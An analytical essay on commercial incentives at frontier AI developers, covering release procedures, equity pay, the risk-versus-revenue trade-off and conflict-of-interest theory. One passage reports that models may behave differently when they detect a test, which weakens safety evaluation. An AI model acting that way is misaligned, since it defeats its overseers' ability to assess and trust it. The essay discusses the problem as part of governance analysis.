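# Commercial incentives at frontier AI developers, and whether staff can judge the safety of their own products

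## How a frontier AI developer decides to release a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Before such a company makes a new model available to customers or the public, with or without restrictions, its own staff, who often own shares in it, have to decide that the model is safe enough. Critics object that people who stand to gain from a release are badly placed to judge its safety. How far the objection holds depends on how companies make release decisions, what psychologists have found about judgement under a conflict of interest, and what developers have done when caution would have cost them money.

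Legislators have so far left the decision with the companies. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety rules and follow them, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar requirements on companies that sign it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that under both, the companies still write the substance of the rules and check their own compliance. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them.

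### From training to the system card

A safety framework is a developer's own published set of rules on which dangers to test for and what to do when a model shows them. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google has the Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail, but a model goes through roughly the same stages under each.

Engineers first train the model, adjusting it on very large amounts of data until it performs well across many tasks. They don't write its abilities in by hand, so nobody knows beforehand exactly what those abilities will be. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic warned investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, and that the company may discover them only after release.

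Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities. They might set it simulated hacking tasks, or have biologists probe how much it could help someone make a pathogen. Under the first version of OpenAI's rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a dedicated Preparedness team ran the evaluations and reported to an internal advisory group. Anthropic's own subject-matter experts carry out its risk assessment. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists outside organisations that have run additional tests on its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

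Staff then compare the findings with the framework's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards are due. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. A model crosses the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed the threshold for automated research if the model could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is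 doing the research.

If a model has or might have crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls for trusted users it exempts from screening, payments to outsiders who find ways around the defences, and security measures against theft of the model.

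The developer also publishes a report with the model, called a system card, that gives its test results and safety findings. Google calls its version a model card. Anthropic also produces a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its public models and some internal ones and explains whether the company thinks the risks are worth taking. The idea behind these documents is the safety case, which comes from older safety engineering and is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic has moved toward this approach. It used to name the tests in advance, but now asks for a strong argument that the danger is contained and doesn't specify how to make it.

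### Who has the last word

At OpenAI, the key body is the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of the company's own leaders. It evaluates whether existing safeguards suffice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The group can recommend release, ask for stronger protections or advise delay, according to AiNews, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and is expected to act on the group's advice. These arrangements date from the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it was still classifying an unreleased model under it.

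Anthropic's procedure is more fully documented. Company experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods, and some trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment or development that follow from it. The officer also decides what the policy means where its wording is unclear.

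The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision after it is made. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes the Trust as a group of financially disinterested trustees with the power to elect a majority of the board. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

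Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so most releases fall between two reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. A Risk Report does not by itself block a release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, counts this as an advantage, on the reasoning that people write more honestly when no release depends on what they write. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but observes that the reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

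Google also assesses its own models and decides whether a model has changed enough to need new tests. In February 2026 it released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google has committed to new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also run more tests internally, which showed that Deep Think could launch safely. Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after Deep Think and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along, which is plausible, but his account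 includes no confirmation from Google.

### Where judgement enters

Latitude is the room for judgement that remains after staff have applied the tests and the written rules. A release decision involves a good deal of latitude, which arises at several points in the process.

Staff judgment enters partly through the choice of tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified beforehand. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the capability thresholds. This was sensible because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise alarms well below the level that matters, and the best tests change often. In the same revision, the company dropped a numerical rule on how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's full abilities, and asked them instead to match the effort a real attacker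 would make. That is arguably a better standard, but it requires someone to estimate how hard a real attacker would try.

Then there is the reading of results. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It drew this conclusion from several days of internal test results together with the assessments of experts. "Cannot rule out" is itself a choice of standard. A company that waited for proof that a model had crossed the line could look at identical scores and report no crossing. (OpenAI took the more cautious course here.)

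Another weakness of test scores is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors this significantly limits the company's ability to assess safety. A reassuring result can mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test, and staff have to decide how much weight to give each explanation.

Even a numerical limit can leave a developer room to decide when it applies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI faced a related dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 and classed as High in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification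 required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text, and no independent body existed to settle the matter before release.

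Developers probably have the most discretion in deciding what counts as "sufficient". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice, but someone must still decide when a model has met them. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in a 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons misuse. It wrote that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon other than those it had concentrated on. It thought these threats were less likely, but said it was uncertain. If it is wrong, the safeguards may work as designed and still provide weaker protection against the more likely threats.

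Finally, Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. No test can measure this, so the company has to use judgment. It also gives its overall risk ratings in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

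In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like, and that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. It went further in its share prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026. In NDTV Profit's paraphrase, the company told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes a related warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Lawyers draft such passages with future lawsuits in mind and tend to list everything that could go wrong, so the wording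 is weak evidence of how often the judgement calls are close. It is better evidence that Anthropic makes such calls, since its Responsible Scaling Policy supports the same conclusion.

### The argument

The people who make these decisions usually receive part of their pay as equity, meaning company shares or options to buy shares at a set price. They gain ownership of it gradually, which is known as vesting. An employee might receive a grant on joining and gain a quarter of it with each year of service. The grant's value depends on how the company performs in the meantime. Critics base the following argument on this pay arrangement and the latitude in the release process.

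1. Staff at a frontier developer gain when the company releases a model.
2. The evidence on whether a model is safe leaves latitude.
3. Where there is latitude, a stake in the outcome bends judgement, even in honest people.
4. Procedures inside the company do not correct this.

Conclusion: the assurances of staff should not, on their own, settle whether a model is safe.

The first premise is mainly about money, though a successful release can also bring promotion and standing. It does not require that every employee gains from every launch. Releases affect employees' finances through the company's performance, and Anthropic told investors that new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue.

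The second premise is about the current state of testing. Better tests could leave less room for judgment, and so less room for bias. If a test gave a clear yes or no that everyone accepted, a judge with a large stake in the outcome could do little to bias the decision short of lying about the result.

The third premise is that a person with a stake can examine the evidence in good faith, reach the convenient conclusion somewhat more often than a person without a stake, and report it sincerely. If this is right, an outsider could learn little from an employee's confidence in their own fairness, because biased and unbiased employees would feel equally sure.

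Any defense of the fourth premise has to account for the procedures companies already have. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Full outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only in limited circumstances, chiefly when the Trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the policy sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone who accepts the fourth premise believes that most of the people involved in these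 checks have a financial stake in the company, and that the rest lack the information or the power to change the result.

The conclusion concerns only how much an outsider should rely on an assurance when there is nothing else to go on. Someone can accept it and still believe that staff understand their models better than anyone else, or that every model released so far was safe enough. Gallagher defends a similar view, that the party with the most to gain from a release also defines "safe enough" and judges whether the model meets that standard. Gallagher says explicitly that negligent people are not the cause of the problem. But Gallagher's party is the company, which would face pressure from rivals and investors even if no employee owned shares, whereas the third premise is about how the person who signs thinks.

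## What companies and their staff gain from a release

The argument's first premise is that staff gain when their employer releases a model. They gain mainly because the company does. Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### Why a new model matters to revenue

Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its Claude models. Usage brought in about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, and subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting on a confidential draft of the prospectus. When a new model can handle more of a business's work, a business that pays by use sends more work and Anthropic's revenue rises at once, whereas a subscriber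 keeps paying the same fee. By September 2026, a group of customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Customers who pay by use can also leave easily. Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. The company now depends slightly less on its largest customers. Two of them each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, but none exceeded 10% in the following nine months, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). But nearly half of its sales go through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google,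 which compete with it in AI.

A lead over rivals may not last long. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that his company struggled to win users for its coding agent in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Code was doing well (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). In the third quarter, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew 70%, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 47%, after more than doubling in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slowdown largely to a run of Claude models that people disliked and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. A one-month delay uses up a third of a three-month lead, and can use up all of a lead that lasts only a few weeks.

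One release is only loosely linked to one quarter's revenue. Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain most of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, and Brockman credited a doubling of sales to businesses, which reflected longer-running investments. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters that OpenAI had informed investors of faster growth after Astra's launch, with annualised revenue of $50 billion. Press reports of this figure differ, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to tell investors that its new product is selling. Revenue depends much more clearly on releases over a year or two. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success rests in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models.

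### Computing costs and the stock market

Anthropic has to reserve computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use. By September 30, 2026, it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within twelve months is slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year if it kept earning the $16.96 billion a quarter it took in during the third quarter. It may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Either party can end a large contract between Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice. Most of the other agreements for computing capacity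 require Anthropic to pay regardless of how much it uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

When a developer owes the same amount for computing power whether or not it uses it, a month of weak sales leaves expensive machines underused, and a popular new model helps pay for them. In 2026, though, Anthropic had too little computing power. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, a report on the German site finanzen.net, the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of capacity at short notice and at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Idle machines are therefore a worry for later years. About half of its computing commitments fall due by the end of 2030, and Anthropic is counting on growth to meet them.

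Investors in a listed company also expect growth. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting options and promised shares. The share sale and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), of which roughly $2 billion went to the seven founders for shares of their own. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and with the new money it could pay the next year's computing bill about three times over. Delaying a release by a month or two would therefore not endanger the company, but it would threaten the growth that investors had paid for.

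OpenAI has not listed yet. It took in about $13 billion in 2025 without making a profit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly refused to list at a value below $1 trillion (The Decoder, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, 2026). In August 2026, as its losses widened, its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In November, Brockman still expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). A company in this position wants to show growth during particular months, and releasing a well-received model is one of the quicker ways to do it. But Altman has also told staff that it could be better to stay private for longer if AI systems might soon improve themselves quickly (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI IPO*).

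### When a risky release pays

Given these incentives, a company may reasonably accept a risk that the public would refuse, though this does not mean it will release a model it believes to be dangerous.

Suppose a company has finished a model and can release it today or test it for another month. With the extra month, the company would find and remove any serious flaw. Releasing a month earlier is worth $5 billion to the company and, for simplicity, the same to society as a whole. There is a 1% chance that the model causes grave harm if released today. That harm would cost the company $200 billion in damages and lost business, and cost society $5,000 billion.

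| Invented example | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a month early | $5bn | $5bn |
| Loss if the harm happens | $200bn | $5,000bn |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $2bn | $50bn |
| Expected result of releasing now | gain of $3bn | loss of $45bn |
| Chance of harm at which waiting becomes better | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The company releases and society would prefer that it wait, even though both agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Both would favour release if the chance were below 0.1% and waiting if it were above 2.5%. They disagree between those thresholds, where the risk is hard to judge because no existing test can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 2% one.

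The example simplifies society's gain from an early release in two ways. Customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it, which would raise the gain, though it would have to exceed $50 billion to change the answer. Some of the company's $5 billion may also be business taken from a rival, which is no gain to society. The assumption that a month of testing removes the whole danger matters less. If testing removed only half, society would still give up $5 billion to save an expected $25 billion.

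### What an accident costs shareholders

Developers and their investors can reply that $200 billion is too low, because accidents bring lawsuits, drive away customers and prompt governments to intervene, and the owners bear all these losses through the share price. This reply is good but limited. Suppose the accident destroyed a company worth $1,300 billion, about what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. The company would then expect to lose $13 billion by releasing early, so it would wait. Its break-even chance of an accident would fall from 2.5% to about 0.4%, much closer to society's.

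There is decent evidence that safety is worth money to a developer. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic presents its mission of responsible development as a competitive advantage that helps it hire talented people, and warns that drifting from the mission could damage the culture it credits for its success. Corporate buyers, who now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, care whether a supplier is dependable, and Brockman said OpenAI had learned that it must build their confidence in the technology to win them. If a dangerous ability is discovered only after release, Anthropic may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to a prospectus passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A government can also stop sales abruptly. In the summer of 2026, according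 to a software executive interviewed by ITPro, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone.

Shareholders might bear only part of the loss from a very large disaster. Anthropic's terms of service limit its liability for what its models do, though it concedes that it could still be liable in some cases. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole insurance industry. A lack of insurance gives the company more reason to be careful, because it would have to cover more of the loss itself, but it can lose only what it has, and the victims bear the rest. In the invented example, even total ruin would make the company pay only $1,300 billion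 of a $5,000 billion harm.

Concern for the share price doesn't seem to do much to deter companies from risking such disasters either. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, commentators wondered whether his alarm would lower the price of the company's listing or delay it, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Investors' estimates did fall that autumn, but The Paypers links the fall to a briefing on the company's finances and a drop in technology shares. Anthropic devoted 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, including risks to humanity's existence, and still sold its shares above the planned price range. Investors may think catastrophe very unlikely, or they may have no reason to pay less for a share because of an event that would also ruin all their other holdings.

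Restraint can also lose a company business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that includes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute was over permitted uses, so it is only loosely comparable to holding back a model.

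A company's interests are probably closest to the public's on failures that customers notice quickly and can trace to one supplier, such as an agent that deletes a client's files or leaks its data. The company pays for those failures and has the money to do so. Its interests differ more from the public's when the victims have no dealings with the company, when the harm comes years later, or when nobody can show whose model contributed, as with an attacker who used several. They also differ when a rival is about to release something similar. A company that waits alone loses sales and may prevent very little harm, even if everyone would be better off if all the companies waited. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

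Anthropic's unusual legal form might narrow the gap between its shareholders' interests and the public's. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its voting structure keeps outside shareholders from forcing a release. But this leaves the balancing to people inside the company, most of whom own part of it.

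### How staff hold their shares

Equity at a young technology company usually comes in one of two forms. A stock option lets the holder buy a share at a set price, called the exercise price, and pays only if the share price rises above it. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually a period of service, and it keeps some value even if the share price falls.

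Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on September 30, 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which carries a Reuters report. Their average exercise price was $2.91. At a share price of $83, a 2% fall would reduce the value of an early employee's option at that exercise price by about 2.1%, almost the same as for a share. A hypothetical later hire with an exercise price of $80 would lose more than half of her paper gain in the same fall. She would have much less money at stake than an early colleague with the same number of options, but she might watch the price more nervously.

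The remaining $46 billion or so was unvested, so staff would receive it only if they stayed. Vesting schedules often start with a cliff, commonly the first anniversary of joining, before which no shares vest. Someone who resigns a month before the cliff leaves with no shares. Unvested shares therefore reward people for staying employed, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for judging a model favourably. Some people do give up unvested equity, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. But according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, said that very few people leave Anthropic and that staff understand what they would give up by going.

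Until a company goes public, staff can normally sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at the price from its latest funding round, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI planned a similar sale in 2026 at $687.69 a share. These sales slightly reduce staff's financial stake in the company, since someone with $2 million in savings has less to lose from a bad year. They also give staff a reason to want the next funding round to go well.

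A lock-up stops insiders from selling shares for a set time after a listing. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 days for the founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. From then on, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Such a plan makes it hard for an employee who sees an alarming test result to sell before the public hears of it, so she keeps her stake while the company decides what to do. However, a release shortly before one of the earlier windows could raise the price at which staff sell, and any harm from the model might appear only afterwards.

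Some staff intend to give much of the money away. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives the terms of Anthropic's donation scheme without naming a source. People hired before May 17, 2024, can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter and receive a one-for-one match. Employees can't get rich from shares they have pledged, but they can still want the price to be high. If the terms are right, an early employee who pledges one share at $83 sends $332 to charity. If she thinks the charity saves lives, she has an unselfish reason to hope the next launch succeeds.

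It is unclear how the wealth is distributed. Hill estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth more than $1 million and that about 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 people hold $1 million or more, but it counts only vested equity and includes former employees. Reuters could not verify either estimate. Anthropic also offers equity to staff who aren't scientists. In 2024 it advertised an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity, which it described as a major part of the pay.

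### Stakes other than money

An employee who owns no shares can still have a lot to lose by opposing a release. Blocking a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on for months is unpleasant, and she has to keep working with them. If she gets a reputation for raising false alarms, people may stop inviting her to the meetings where decisions are made. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country if she loses her job and can't find another sponsor in time.

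Not all of these pressures encourage release. A safety researcher builds her reputation partly by finding dangerous behaviour that others missed, and her closest colleagues may admire her for delaying a launch. Whether employees gain more respect by supporting a release or by delaying it depends a lot on their team, and there is little public evidence on how common either incentive is.

Belief in the mission may be the hardest stake to remove. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. An employee who accepts this can see a successful launch as a contribution to safety, because it pays for research and keeps a careful company among the leaders. She may be right, but her belief gives her a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to hope for good test results. Paying her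 in cash instead of equity would remove only the financial reason.

### What one employee gains by shading a verdict

A second invented example suggests that most staff would gain little by putting their financial interests first, despite the large sums in the prospectus.

An employee who is helping to decide whether a model is ready holds $10 million in her company's shares. She believes that a delay would cut their value by 2%, or $200,000. Because many other people are involved, her verdict has only a 5% chance of changing the decision. Her expected gain from biasing her verdict towards release is therefore 5% of $200,000, or $10,000.

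This gain is small for someone with $10 million, and dishonesty is also risky. If she earns $500,000 a year, a 2% chance of being caught and losing a year's pay would cancel the whole gain. The assumed 2% fall in the share price is also a high estimate. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $5.7 billion a month, less than 0.5% of its market value. A month's delay would lower the share price by 2% only if investors took it as a sign of a worse problem, such as the company falling behind its rivals.

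Founders have much more money at stake. Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). That averages about $21 billion each, and 2% of $21 billion is more than $400 million. Amodei is also one of the two people who make the final determination under Anthropic's safety policy, so his influence is far above 5%. A cynic could explain a founder's biased decision by the money alone, though another $400 million may not matter much to someone that rich.

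Most of the people who run the tests and draft the reports are in a position more like the employee's. Arguing that they are biased requires evidence that a stake changes how people read ambiguous results even when they aren't trying to profit from the answer, because calculated self-interest alone can't support the claim.

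## Conflict of interest, and how much it discounts a judgement

An employee who never tries to profit from a judgement can still have a conflict of interest, because the term describes her situation rather than her conduct. Philosophers and doctors have argued over its meaning since the 1980s. Their definitions apply fairly well to AI developers, though these writers mostly had in mind professionals with a clear duty to a patient or client.

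### The definitions

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, published a definition of conflict of interest in 1982 that later writers still start from. On his view, a person has a conflict of interest if she has to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to interfere with her doing so properly. Davis calls this the standard view, according to *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, a Metapsychology review of a later book on the subject. He writes in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* that the essence of the problem is "the undermining of independent judgment".

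Medicine took much of its vocabulary for conflicts of interest from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) distinguished primary from secondary interests. A primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and a secondary interest is something else she stands to gain, such as money. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes the definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest".

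In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, reworked Thompson's definition. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or actions regarding a primary one. Under Thompson's wording, a company might argue that its staff show no tendency to be unduly influenced. That argument fails under the committee's definition, because the conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it.

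The committee's list of secondary interests includes money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee said that money isn't necessarily more corrupting than the other interests.

In a release decision, the primary interest is a correct judgement of whether the model is safe enough. The secondary interests are the share price, the evaluator's career and her standing with colleagues. Davis's requirement that she judge on someone else's behalf is harder to apply. A doctor judges for a patient, but an evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic works for a company that may legitimately seek a return for its shareholders. Someone could argue that she therefore owes the public nothing and has an ordinary job with no conflict of interest.

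A critic can answer this without appealing to a professional code, because the companies publish their safety judgements and expect customers and governments to rely on them. The law also leaves the assessment to the developer, so nobody else has to judge a model's safety before release on behalf of the people it might harm.

### Bias, corruption and clashing duties

Bias is a distortion in a judgement, and a conflict of interest is a condition that makes bias more likely. An evaluator with a large shareholding may still judge fairly, and one with no shares may be biased because she loves the technology. Corruption is a separate problem that calls for a fraud investigation, for example when an engineer takes money to change a test score. The National Academies committee makes the same point about doctors, arguing that once a gift has distorted a decision, the offence becomes malpractice,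 misconduct or a kickback and calls for other procedures.

The committee uses "conflict of obligation" for a hard choice between two duties that involves no private gain. Its example is a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease. She owes the patient confidentiality and owes protection to the person he might infect, and neither duty is secondary. But lawyers call it a conflict of interest when one lawyer represents both sides of a case, which would be a clash of obligations according to an appendix to the National Academies report.

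This distinction helps with employees who believe their company's success makes AI safer. A chief executive who weighs a model's dangers against the safety research it would pay for may face a real clash of obligations. A tester has the narrower job of reporting what the model can do. If her hopes for the company's mission influence her report, they are a secondary interest, however admirable.

Self-interest alone isn't a conflict of interest. A car dealer wants to sell the car, but the buyer knows this and doesn't rely on him for neutral advice. Likewise, a developer's sales team has no conflict of interest unless someone asks it to certify that the product is safe.

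Institutions can have conflicts of their own. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* describes the death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999, during a gene-transfer trial run by a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The institute's director, who led the research, had founded the company that developed the treatment and still had a stake in it. The university and several past and present officials had financial interests in the company too, so replacing the director would not have removed the conflict.

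A frontier developer is in a similar position. Even if it paid every evaluator only in cash, it would still employ them and gain from a release. Universities can at least ask another institution's ethics board to review a trial in which they have a stake. It is unclear how much such measures achieve, because the committee found no systematic research on institutional conflicts or on policies for managing them.

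### Four hard cases

Conflicts also differ in severity. The committee judges the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It judges the possible harm by what is at stake, how far the consequences reach, and how accountable the decision-maker is.

A safety evaluator who receives shares as pay has a fairly severe conflict on this scale. The committee recommends measuring a financial interest against typical income in the profession, and her shares may be worth many times her salary. The severity also depends on how much discretion her job gives her. The committee contrasts the lead investigator of a clinical trial, who makes innumerable and often hidden decisions, with a laboratory technician, who usually has less room to influence the result. A tester who runs a fixed set of hacking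 tasks is closer to the technician, while a colleague who picks the tasks and decides whether the safeguards suffice is closer to the lead investigator. Review by others reduces the severity only if the reviewers have no conflicts themselves, which rules out most of her coworkers.

She may say that the shares have never affected her. Even if that is true, she would still have a conflict of interest under Martin and Gabard's definition, quoted in Metapsychology, which also covers interests that would make a typical person in the role less likely to fulfil their duties. It also doesn't matter that the shares come from her own employer. The philosopher Carson argues that conflicts of interest are built into many professional relationships and need no outside tie.

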